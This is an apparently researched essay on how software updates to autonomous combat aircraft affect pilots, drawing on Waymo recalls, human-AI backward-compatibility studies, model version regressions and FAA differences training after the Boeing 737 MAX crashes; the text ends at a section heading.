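A software update introduced a fault into Waymo's cars in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update, dated 20 August, changed how they predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the red lights were still flashing. The recall covered 3,067 cars, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. The older feature hadn't caused this behaviour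 before the update, so a test of the new predictions alone could easily have missed it.

Engineers can limit the damage from a faulty software update by loading it into a few aircraft first. This usually reveals common faults but often misses rare ones. If a fault appears on one flight in 200, ten aircraft that each fly once a day for ten days have only about a 39% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

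A software correction to a CCA persists between sorties, whereas a pilot might forget one. A later version of the software can still undo the correction, especially if engineers retrain a model, because retraining can alter behaviour they meant to leave alone. They can guard against this by making the failed mission a test that every later version has to pass.

Pilots know when they have learned a new tactic, but they may see no sign that software has been corrected. Epperson told the February panel that an F-22 should be able to work with updated mission autonomy immediately because the control interface stays the same. Pilots therefore don't have to learn new controls, but the autonomy may now fly differently in response to the same inputs.

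### A fix by the next morning

Jensen told the same panel that his "dream" was to debrief a flight, send the fault to the vendor and load the fix the next morning. He said this "might be a little ways off" but thought it achievable, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's transcript. Helfrich said the Air Force had written its contracts so that vendors earn money by acting on operators' feedback. He objects to being asked whether the mission autonomy will be ready on day one, because he regards that version as the first of many.

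The Air Force's best evidence that it could change software quickly was a flight on 24 February 2026, the day before the panel. *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's Hivemind to Anduril's Lattice in the air and repeated the same test points. The Air Force wasn't considering Lattice for the first batch of CCAs, so the flight tested the standard connection between the two layers of software rather than a planned replacement.

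The flight showed that an aircraft can change its mission autonomy without disturbing the software that keeps it flying safely. It didn't show how quickly a firm can find a fault, write a correction and test it, because both packages were ready before take-off. According to Kendall, the X-62A's testers adjusted its software overnight, which is closer to what Jensen wants, but that aircraft had people aboard who could take over if the new version flew badly.

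Simulation could fit months of flight testing into one night. If engineers want to be 95% sure that the corrected software fails on fewer than one mission in 1,000, the rule of thumb for trust requires about 3,000 consecutive missions without a failure. At 20 minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of flying. One hundred computers running at ten times normal speed would finish in an hour, while a unit flying ten real missions a day would need 300 days. The Air Force already runs continuous simulations at faster than normal speed to test software that will fly F-16s, according to *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, from AFLCMC, the centre that manages its aircraft programmes. The simulated fights began in 2024 with one aircraft against one and moved on to two against two.

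However, the simulator has to reproduce the fault. If the CCA turned early because of a radar reflection that the simulator leaves out, the uncorrected software would also pass all 3,000 missions. Engineers would first have to recreate the reflection, which might take longer than writing the correction. They would also need detailed records of the flight. *Developing the Human Machine Teaming (HMT) Ecosystem* (MacAllister, Nicolas and colleagues, 2023) points out that the services have traditionally collected such data only from test aircraft. Ordinary aircraft usually record too little for engineers to trace a performance problem. For an overnight fix, every CCA in every squadron would have to record as much as a prototype does now.

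### Whether copied skill replaces training

*Ready, Fire, Aim* disputes the argument that the Air Force will need much less training if engineers can correct a CCA overnight and copy the result to all the others. Browne, Harp and two colleagues, who wrote the paper, are Air Force officers with experience of test flying, stealth fighters and drones. In the view they dispute, every robot is as skilled as every other, software can reproduce a new skill without limit, and the long, expensive training of people becomes "a copy-and-paste operation".

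Software could greatly reduce the time and money spent on training. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then running an AI programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Aerospace America that a new pilot takes perhaps one to two years to become proficient at fights of four aircraft against four. The Air Force has to pay for that training for each of 100 pilots, and then for the practice that keeps them proficient. Once a software package can do the same job, engineers can load it into 100 aircraft, and its performance will not decline after a month without flying.

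The software has to practise before anyone copies it. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown a modified F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a pilot aboard who could take back control by flipping a switch. Valpiani said the agents will build up their skills as human students do, starting with dogfights, moving on to single opponents at greater distances, and then fighting in pairs and in fours. Trimble, in *Debrief*, also describes training that closely resembles the human syllabus, beginning with tactical intercepts, in which a pilot finds and flies to meet another aircraft. The agents had already trained for thousands of hours in simulation. In DARPA's earlier X-62A flights, agents received perfect information about simulated opponents, but these agents have to use the F-16's real sensors.

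DARPA plans to pass the resulting agents to the CCA programme. The Air Force would then pay for machine training once per software version rather than once per aircraft. This would save a lot of money, but less if engineers change the software often and each large change means repeating part of the course.

The argument is therefore strong for the machines, but it doesn't show that their crews need less training. Copying a skill into a CCA teaches its pilot nothing and gives her more behaviour to predict. Epperson said the mission autonomy will change "quite a bit" before squadrons receive it, and his units are still learning which changes matter to the person giving the orders. Browne and colleagues add that supervising unreliable aircraft will take up pilots' attention in the middle of a fight. MacAllister and colleagues expect that mission support staff will need practice too, in developing,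 testing, releasing and reloading the software's behaviours.

Opponents can also exploit copied software, because every copy has the same weaknesses. Browne and colleagues cite KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Another program, trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, beat it in more than 97% of their games. If an enemy discovered that a CCA turns away whenever a radar tracks it, he could try the same trick on every CCA with that software. Human wingmen would react differently from one another, and those who survived would warn the rest.

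Copying software also helps the side flying the collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), since engineers can send a correction to every CCA long before instructors could retrain a force of human pilots. How much the enemy gains from a weakness depends on how long the engineers take to correct it and whether the correction creates another. Until the correction arrives, the pilots need a tactic for flying with CCAs that the enemy knows how to turn away.

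Browne and colleagues also doubt that the Air Force can gather the data to train such software for a war that hasn't happened. They cite a breast cancer detection program whose accuracy fell from 93% to 70% when researchers moved it to another hospital with different lighting, patients and procedures. Instructors teach a human wingman to handle situations he hasn't seen, rather than trying to show him everything he might meet.

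Parts of their case have weakened since 2025. They named Waymo among the companies that had not yet successfully deployed fully autonomous cars, and its fleet now numbers in the thousands. They also objected that AI pilots had fought only with perfect information, which the F-16 flights are meant to change. But their point about opponents still holds, because an enemy air force will do its best to find situations that defeat an AI pilot, while road crews don't place cones to defeat Waymo's software. Valpiani, who is much more hopeful about the technology, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it.

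### Which remedy the early turn needs

Sometimes the fault is in the plan rather than the aircraft's software. If the CCA had turned at 25 miles as planned and the enemy had still noticed the crewed jets, the crew would need a better plan, perhaps with the jets approaching from farther round the side. The vendor could program the CCA to fly closer before turning, but that might lose the aircraft without hiding the jets.

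The badly ranked priority needs a software change, because pilot training cannot change a ranking in the CCA's code. But how much risk the aircraft should accept is a tactical judgement for a commander, because a firm that raised the risk limit on its own could get more aircraft shot down.

If the CCA misjudged the distance to the enemy, the remedy depends on why. Engineers can correct software that processed good radar data wrongly. But if the enemy was jamming the radar, the aircraft may have had no good data, and rewriting the turning rule won't supply any. The crew then needs another tactic, such as getting the distance from a second aircraft or having the pilot order the turn herself. It would also help if engineers made the CCA report when its estimate is poor, so that the pilot knows when to use that tactic.

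The unclear order could call for both remedies. Instructors can teach pilots that "short" on the tablet means a short run. Engineers can replace the word with a distance in miles, which protects pilots who missed the lesson. They should not keep the word and quietly change its meaning to a short distance from the enemy. Pilots who had learned the old meaning would then give wrong orders, because the screen would look the same.

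MacAllister and colleagues propose that analysts look for such causes across many missions. The analysts would ask whether their side won and, if not, why. They would also measure each agent's performance separately to find the conditions in which it works badly. If they found that CCAs often misjudge distances under jamming, engineers could work on the software while weapons instructors wrote tactics that don't depend on those distances.

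Quick software changes might tempt crews to ask the vendor to fix every disappointing result. A pilot who gave a careless order may find it easier to report a fault in the CCA than to explain her mistake to the squadron. Epperson wants crews to debrief the human's performance as critically as the machine's. Otherwise, engineers could adjust the software overnight to compensate for one pilot's error, and the aircraft would then respond wrongly when the next pilot gives the order correctly.

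### How quickly Waymo has repaired its cars

Waymo has nearly every advantage for quick repair. It owns its cars, writes their driving software, can restrict or update the whole fleet, and does not operate under fire. Even so, correcting how its cars responded to school buses took eight weeks from the first known incident. On 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the bus had withdrawn its stop sign. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and loaded the new software in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then its cars had received 12 citations for the fault.

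Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported on 9 November that most incidents had come after the correction, and that the regulator was reviewing whether it had been adequate. This is weaker evidence that the correction failed than it seems, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months before the correction, and nearly a year had passed since. Even if the correction had halved the monthly rate, about three-quarters of the incidents would have come afterwards. But halving the rate would still be a poor result for cars that pass children getting off a bus.

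The freeway repair was similar. Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May 2026, and Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. The software remedy was still under development when Waymo reported the recall on 12 June (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo began installing it on 16 June and finished on 29 June, six weeks after the incident. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Changing those weights is much like changing the rank of escape in the early-turn example.

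*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo filed a new recall, which appeared to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. On 30 November it still had no software remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways instead. The June correction had not solved the problem, though it may have prevented other entries into closed lanes.

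A second recall that Waymo filed the same day went better. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo completed the update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. This was probably because engineers can describe the fault in a sentence and build tests for it, whereas road crews can close a freeway lane in many ways. Jensen's overnight fix is similarly more plausible for a CCA that turns the wrong way after one particular order than for one that often misreads what the enemy is doing.

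Recalls probably make software repair look slower than it usually is, since they involve the faults serious enough to reach a regulator. Waymo can correct a jerky stop without filing a recall. The Air Force could test an unfinished correction over an empty desert, which Waymo can't do with paying passengers. But Waymo collects examples from thousands of cars every day, while the Air Force sent four CCAs to its December exercise.

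On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded that same day by keeping its 3,791 driverless cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It applied the restriction through the cars' maps and weather controls, but limiting where the cars drive is closer to a change of tactics than to a repair. Waymo was still developing the final remedy on 6 May.

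A CCA squadron could respond to the early turn in the same way. On the evening of the failed attack, its commander could forbid pilots from sending a CCA towards an enemy radar ahead of crewed jets, and every crew would hear the rule at the next morning's briefing. The squadron would lose a useful tactic while the rule lasted. Its pilots would also have to know exactly which software version made the rule unnecessary, and whether the CCA they were about to direct was running it.

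## When an update makes the crew's knowledge wrong

A pilot who doesn't know which version is aboard can do worse with a corrected CCA than with a faulty one. Suppose her squadron has flown for months with CCAs that turn away at 35 miles, and she has learned to start the crewed jets' run early to allow for it. Engineers correct the ranking overnight, and the next day the CCA flies on to 25 miles, as its designers intended. Her mental model is still of the old version, so she starts the run early again. The jets had planned to attack when the enemy turned to chase the CCA, and they now have to wait near the enemy while the CCA flies another ten miles.

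### Compatible updates

The idea of measuring this effect comes from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They studied simple teamwork in which a system recommends an action and a person either accepts it or does something else. Their shorter companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will soon be back in hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients, and she accepts its wrong advice about some of them.

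Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the same test to what a user has learned. Let *h*₁ be the old version and *h*₂ the new one. *A*(*x*, *u*) is true if action *u* is appropriate in case *x*, and *m*(*x*) is true if the user trusts the system in that case. An update is locally compatible with a user if, for every case *x*,

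[*m*(*x*) and *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*))] ⇒ *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)).

An update is locally compatible with a user if the new version is right wherever she trusted the old version and it was right. Suppose a pilot always checks a CCA's identifications in haze. An update that adds errors only in haze is locally compatible with her, because she wasn't relying on them there. It isn't compatible with a colleague who accepts identifications in haze that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

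An update is globally compatible if the new version is right in every case where the old one was, whatever anyone believed:

*A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) ⇒ *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)).

This is the safer standard for a CCA, since dozens of people may deal with one aircraft in a day and engineers can't keep track of what each of them trusts. Few real updates meet it, so Bansal and colleagues also define a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right:

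*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

Suppose the old version identifies 80 of 100 aircraft correctly, and the new one identifies 85, including only 70 of the original 80. The score is 70/80, or 0.875. The update has corrected 15 errors and introduced 10, but the rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% shows only the net gain of 5.

### A game with an update halfway through

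To test whether such updates hurt, Bansal and colleagues built a web game in which online workers labelled 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The program set the true labels at random, so prior skill didn't help and players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. They could only learn which objects Marvin got wrong, for example every blue square.

For each object, a player could accept Marvin's label or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right label earned $0.04, and accepting a wrong one cost $0.16. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every label would earn nothing on average. Players could make money only by learning Marvin's error boundary.

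At the 75th decision, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the error boundary stayed the same. A second group received a compatible update, after which Marvin might, for example, make mistakes only on small blue squares. The third received an incompatible update, and Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it had previously labelled correctly.

Players with the compatible update did better than players whose Marvin never changed. Those with the incompatible update did worse, even though their Marvin had become more accurate. Their performance dropped after the update and then levelled off as they learned the new boundary.

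The game made relearning unusually easy. The errors followed a rule based on two or three visible features, and players saw the result of every decision immediately. An incompatible update still did harm under these conditions, which is good evidence that the problem is real, though the size of the loss depends on the rewards the researchers chose.

### What relearning costs

Those rewards can be used to work out the cost for a player who knows the old errors perfectly. Suppose the update puts new errors into 10% of all cases, all of them cases she trusts. (The 10% is an assumption.)

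| | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Average earnings per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, errors known | 80% | 0% | $0.032 |
| New version, old beliefs | 70% | 10% | $0.012 |
| New version, errors relearned | 85% | 0% | $0.034 |

Each decision she makes on old beliefs costs her $0.020 compared with having no update. Each decision after relearning gains her $0.002, so she needs ten of these to make up for one made on old beliefs. With 75 decisions left in the game, she would have to relearn within six to come out ahead. But new errors occur at a rate of one in ten, so she would probably see at most one in those six decisions, which is too few to work out a rule from.

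A compatible update with the same accuracy would never cost her money. She would still earn $0.032 with her old beliefs, and $0.034 once she discovered that she could accept some labels she had been computing. That might take a long time, because a player who always computes blue squares has no particular reason to notice that Marvin now gets most of them right. A pilot could likewise keep checking a camera in haze long after engineers had fixed it.

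### Training a system to keep its right answers

Ordinary training does nothing to make updates compatible. It adjusts a system to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the system's answers get worse, and the usual loss *L* takes no account of earlier versions. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty that they call dissonance:

*L*c = *L* + *λ* · *D*.

*D* equals the new version's loss in cases where the old version was right and zero elsewhere, and *λ* sets the weight given to *D*. If *λ* is 2, an error counts three times as much in a case the old version got right as in one it got wrong.

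They first measured how compatible updates are without the penalty. For three tasks, they trained an old version on 200 records and a new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The ranking score in the table is the chance that the system gives a higher risk to, for example, a patient who died than to one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Prediction | Method | Ranking score, old to new | Compatibility score |
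|---|---|---|---|
| Will a convict reoffend? | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | Neural network | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Will a borrower fail to repay? | Logistic regression | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.66 |
| | Neural network | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.40 |
| | Neural network | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every new version ranked cases better than the old one, but each got wrong at least 24% of the cases the old version had got right. The largest loss was 60%, for logistic regression predicting hospital deaths. The neural network lost 24% on the same task, so the task alone does not explain the larger loss. The updates went from 200 records to 5,000, a much bigger change than most, so the losses were probably larger than engineers would usually see.

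Adding the penalty let developers make logistic regression noticeably more compatible with little loss of performance, but further gains in compatibility reduced performance more. Bansal and colleagues also trained the new version to imitate the old one's answers. This worked less well, and one form of imitation also pushed the new version towards the old one's mistakes.

### Updates fitted to one user

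The penalty counts everybody's cases equally, but a doctor who sees only moles on faces doesn't care about new errors about moles on backs. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) gave extra weight to the cases in one user's history. They tried eight ways of setting the weights, used part of each user's records to choose the best one for that user, and tested it on another part. They measured the area under a curve of accuracy against compatibility, which is larger when a user gives up less accuracy for the same compatibility.

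The improvement averaged around 20% in two sets of students' answers to exercises, and exceeded 300% for one student. But for six of the 20 students whose results Martinez and colleagues list, results were slightly or moderately worse with the chosen weights than with none. Average gains were smaller, at 13% and 5%, when the "user" was a whole group of people. Personalisation generally seemed to help most when a user's cases differed a lot from everyone else's. Martinez and colleagues worked only from stored records, so they didn't test whether anyone did better work with a personalised update. Their method also assumes that a user's future cases will resemble past ones.

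That assumption is a poor one for a fighter squadron, which might train over desert and fight over sea. A CCA also changes hands too often for engineers to fit it to one pilot, and fitting it to a squadron has a similar drawback. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) illustrates this drawback with a doctor who works at two hospitals. Each hospital has updated its copy of the same diagnostic system on local patients, so the same symptoms can produce different diagnoses. Similarly, a pilot who borrowed another squadron's CCA could find that it behaved differently from her own, even though the two aircraft looked identical.

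### Newer models still lose right answers

Later studies find the same problem in language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined updates to small models that anyone can download. They call a right answer that becomes wrong a "negative flip", and the negative flip rate is one minus the compatibility score. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, an old version of the Qwen model correctly answered the blue whale, but its successor answered the howler monkey. The five main updates raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 percentage points. Yet on one set of programming problems, where no old version solved more than 125, each new version failed at least 10 that its predecessor had solved.

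On multiple-choice questions, the new errors tended to fall where the old version had been unsure, but this pattern was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming. Sheng and Lu tried several other warning signs, and none worked best for every task and update. If CCAs are similar, pilots can't assume that an update will cause new errors only where the old version was unsure.

Updates to large commercial models vary greatly in how many right answers they turn wrong. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how well passages of text answered a search query, using the same instructions each time. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, 28.0% of grades went from right to wrong under the simpler instructions. The paper presents this as a share of the old model's right answers, but accuracy fell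 from about 58% to 37%, which is possible only if it is a share of all grades. The newer model therefore got nearly half of the older model's right answers wrong. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of grades went from right to wrong, or about one in 20 of the old model's right answers, so small updates can be fairly compatible.

If engineers reload the old version because an update went badly, a pilot who has already learned the new version faces another incompatible update. In the same study, going from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of grades from right to wrong, while going back turned 21.8% from right to wrong.

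### How people adapt

People can't start relearning until they notice that something has changed for the worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected the moves of a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. After each round, the program picked a ready-made version of the agent that agreed well with the corrections. This sometimes made the agent worse, and the researchers had told participants that it could.

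One group watched the old and new versions side by side on the board they had just corrected. When the update was harmful overall, they picked the better version only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Another group watched the two versions on a board chosen to maximise the difference in their scores, and picked the better one 72.7% of the time. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so asking them whether the demonstration helped would not have revealed the difference.

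Some Tesla drivers test updates in the less effective way. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study of people using a test version of the company's self-driving software, one driver described trying each update "on the same sections of road". If the car did something really bad there a few times, the driver stopped using the software on that stretch until the next release. Others stopped using a bad release almost entirely. Retesting a familiar road helps drivers learn how the update behaves there, but the grid experiment suggests it can miss what has got worse elsewhere. These drivers are the closest parallel to CCA pilots, since they supervise a moving machine whose software keeps changing, but interviews can't measure how much an update harmed their driving.

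People may also be slow to act on what they notice. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each took advice from an AI 30 times. After each piece of advice, they learned whether it was right and estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. They left their estimate unchanged 67.3% of the time. When they did change it, the change was close to what a standard statistical rule would give. Some estimates may have stayed the same only because people rounded them, and nobody updated the AI during the experiment. Still, if pilots behave similarly, they may see a new error several times before they change how they use the aircraft.

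Without feedback, a pilot may not relearn at all. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned that a language model had argued for a false answer in four rounds in a row. It still persuaded them 61% of the time when they had been unsure of their own answer, and 21% when they had been very confident. In trials without feedback, the figures were 89% and 44%. The players in Bansal's game had feedback after every decision, but a CCA pilot may not find out until the debrief whether the aircraft she attacked was an enemy, so she could go on accepting a new kind of error for a whole mission.

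The machine's information about its user can go out of date too. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) warns that a car's stored profile of its driver may mislead both car and driver after a software update, and calls for long-term studies of whether drivers recognise the car's changed limits. Suppose a CCA sends its pilot camera pictures only in haze, because it has recorded that she always checks identifications then. If an update makes its identification errors occur in low sun instead, it will still send the pictures only in haze, although she now needs them in low sun.

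### A machine that keeps moving

A compatibility score compares two answers to the same question, but a CCA in flight doesn't give answers that anyone can simply mark right or wrong. Hatherley points out that medicine already has this problem, because doctors have no agreed test for sepsis against which to score a diagnosis. The pilot in the earlier example came to rely on a CCA's habit of turning left after each search leg. If a new version turned right and still found every target, the update would get a perfect score, but she might collide with the CCA.

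The early turn has the same problem in a less obvious form. Turning at 35 miles was an error, so correcting it does not lower the score, even though the correction spoils the tactic pilots had built around it. In the game, players dealt with a known error by computing the answer themselves, which remained safe after Marvin improved. Pilots in a formation may instead deal with an error by relying on the machine to keep making it.

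Engineers therefore need to measure changes in behaviour as well as new errors. They could fly the old and new versions through the same simulated missions and count how often the new one strays more than, say, a mile or ten seconds from the old one's path. Someone who knows how crews use the aircraft would then have to review those cases, because many will be harmless and some will be the improvement the engineers wanted.

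The two versions would soon be in different situations. In the game, Marvin's answer about one object did not affect which object came next, but an aircraft that turns earlier meets different threats afterwards. Suppose a CCA makes one decision a second and the two versions agree on 99% of them. If disagreements are independent, the chance that the versions agree throughout a five-minute fight is only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). Many of the disagreements will be trivial, but a score calculated one decision at a time could be high even if whole missions turned out differently.

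The pilot also has fewer ways to protect herself than the player did. Marvin waited for the player's decision, but a CCA keeps flying while the pilot decides. The player could always choose "compute", which was always right, whereas a pilot who takes over the CCA's job has less attention for her own. Errors can also be much more serious. If a wrong label in the game had cost $1.60, the player would have needed 82 decisions based on relearned beliefs to make up for one based on old beliefs. No number of correct identifications makes up for shooting down a friendly aircraft.

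Finally, the game had one player and one Marvin, but a change to the CCA's software affects every pilot who works with it. If 50 pilots each make 20 decisions on old beliefs before they relearn, that is 1,000 decisions. At the game's original rewards, the pilots would have to make 10,000 decisions after relearning to make up for them. If another incompatible version arrives before then, the updates may do the force more harm than good.

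## How crews should retrain when the software changes

Pilots who act on old beliefs about the software can make damaging mistakes, so the Air Force has good reason to teach them about an update before they fly with it. At the February 2026 panel, Penney said that humans will have to adapt when engineers adapt the autonomy to conditions in battle, and asked how the service would train them. Epperson replied that the Experimental Operations Unit and a test squadron at Nellis were working out what aircrews need. "We're not there yet," he said, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's transcript. He expects the answer to come from repeated flights with the aircraft and to become part of the tactics Jensen's unit writes.

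The National Academies committee found in 2022 that instructors will have to keep reassessing the training for human-AI teams, because a machine teammate can continue to learn and update its skills. It listed this among ten research gaps, but none of its six research objectives deals with updates directly.

### Differences training in civil aviation

Airlines already retrain pilots when an aircraft changes. Differences training covers only what has changed between two versions, so a pilot who flies the older one doesn't have to repeat the whole course. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, divides differences training into five levels. The following table is based on the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025).

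| Level | Training | When it is enough | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or a revised manual page | Pilots stay safe even if they never read it or forget it | None at the time |
| B | A lecture, video or computer course | The systems work in similar ways, but pilots have to understand the difference | Written or oral test |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces particular systems | Pilots need a new skill with one system or task | Test on a similar device |
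| D | Practice on a device that reproduces manoeuvres in real time | Pilots have to combine several skills | Test on a similar device |
| E | Practice in a high-fidelity simulator or the aircraft | The differences affect the whole task, and often how the aircraft handles | Full proficiency check |

If a difference affects neither safety nor what pilots must know and be able to do, the FAA assigns no level at all.

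The manufacturer lists the differences between the old aircraft and the new one, notes whether each changes how the aircraft flies or which procedures the crew follows, and proposes a level. A board of FAA specialists can approve minor changes by analysis. Otherwise, the board tests the proposal on pilots who are qualified on the old aircraft and have had no training on the new one. If the manufacturer has proposed Level A or B, these pilots fly a check in the old aircraft, to establish how well they normally perform, and then a check in the new one.

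For larger differences, the board starts by comparing how the two aircraft handle. If the pilots can't fly the new one acceptably without training, the board assigns Level E. If they can, they take the proposed differences training, pass a check, and then fly realistic trips with ordinary weather, routes and air traffic control. The highest level required for any single difference becomes the minimum for the whole aircraft.

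### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2017, the FAA assigned Level B training to the Boeing 737 MAX based on an outdated description of its flight-control software. The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and made its nose rise in one sharp, high-speed turn. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

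In June 2015, Boeing told the FAA group responsible for training that MCAS could act only in a high-speed turn that airline pilots wouldn't normally fly. Boeing then widened the range of speeds at which MCAS could act from 0.6–0.8 times the speed of sound to 0.2–0.8, which includes speeds around take-off and landing. It told the FAA staff who assess airworthiness about the change, but not the training group. Boeing admitted this in a January 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice.

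The training group still didn't know about the change when it provisionally assigned Level B in August 2016. In November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX found MCAS acting at low speed in a simulator. "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," he wrote to a colleague. The two then concealed the change, and he twice asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of its training report because it lay outside normal flight. The FAA agreed, so the manuals and courses didn't mention MCAS either.

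Boeing had a strong commercial motive to favour Level B training, which a pilot could complete on a tablet within hours. For Level D, an airline would have had to send each pilot to a simulator that cost millions of dollars, and do without that pilot's flying in the meantime.

On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed near Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed all 157. MCAS had activated on both flights. In the Lion Air crash, it relied on a single sensor that gave false readings, according to Indonesian investigators, as reported by PBS. The Lion Air pilots hadn't known about the software. According to Fortune (2024), the Ethiopian pilots had known about it but couldn't control the aircraft when a faulty sensor set it off.

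Better training would not have removed the design faults. The final Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). Ethiopian investigators named only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause. According to Flightradar24, the American and French accident agencies published separate comments, a very unusual step.

The FAA increased the training it proposed for pilots of the repaired aircraft. In April 2019, its board proposed more instruction on MCAS but no extra simulator sessions (Insurance Journal, 2019). By October 2020, the FAA was proposing that every pilot experience MCAS in a full flight simulator (AIN, 2020). Boeing kept working on the software between the two proposals, so they don't concern exactly the same aircraft.

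The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020) sets out the final requirements. Before flying a MAX with flight-control software version P12.1.2 or later, each pilot had to recover from a stall or near-stall while MCAS was acting. Each also had to use the manual trim controls to deal with a stabiliser that kept moving by itself. One pilot in each crew had to fly a take-off with a false sensor reading. At least every 36 months, pilots have to practise again how to handle the moving stabiliser, use manual trim and respond to unreliable airspeed readings.

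The FAA required only Level A training for an update to the same aircraft's navigation computer, from version U13 to U14. The size of a software change is therefore a poor guide to how much training it needs. MCAS is fairly easy to explain, and the FAA kept its ordinary rating at Level B, adding the simulator work as a special requirement. But a crew can understand how a system works and still be unable to handle its failures, as the Ethiopian crash suggests. A bulletin plainly wasn't enough for that crew, though nobody can be sure that simulator practice would have saved them.

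The case also shows that an assessment of training is valid only for the software that the assessors knew about. With CCAs, the same gap in knowledge could arise without any fraud. A vendor's engineers might tell the flight-safety testers about a change and assume that the testers would tell the instructors.

### From a fixed rule to a retrained model

In its 2025 guidance, the FAA asks airliner manufacturers to describe any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, explain how it can fail, and justify their assumptions about how quickly pilots will respond to serious failures. The guidance would have exposed MCAS, but it is much less useful for an autonomous system. A CCA chooses nearly all its manoeuvres without specific commands, so a full description would have to cover all of its mission autonomy.

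An engineer could have written down MCAS's rule, and how Boeing had changed it, on one page. When engineers retrain a model, however, they may not know which of its choices have changed, so they have to compare the two versions in simulation to list the differences.

The FAA's method also relies on new versions being rare. Almost 11 months passed between the provisional level for the MAX and the published report. If a firm released 12 versions of its mission autonomy in a year, a pilot might have to move between any of 66 pairs of versions (12 × 11 / 2). Small changes can also add up. Suppose each of ten updates moves a CCA's turn one mile closer to the enemy. A pilot who flies every week may adjust easily, but one who returns after ten updates will find that a turn she expects at 35 miles now comes at 25.

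The Air Force could borrow the FAA's practice of testing pilots before training them. Ten pilots who know the old software would fly a set of simulated missions with it, then similar missions with the new version, without being told what had changed. If they did as well as before, a short notice would probably be enough. If they did worse, another ten pilots would receive the proposed briefing and fly the new version. Instructors would add simulator practice only if the briefing didn't solve the problem.

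Such a test can miss problems that affect only a few pilots. If a change would cause one pilot in five to make a mistake, the chance that none of the ten makes it is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). If it would affect one in 20, the chance is about 60%. The pilots should also come from ordinary squadrons, since test pilots who work with the software every day may adapt unusually quickly. For large airliners, the FAA now includes airline pilots with varying amounts of experience among its test subjects.

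### Four kinds of update

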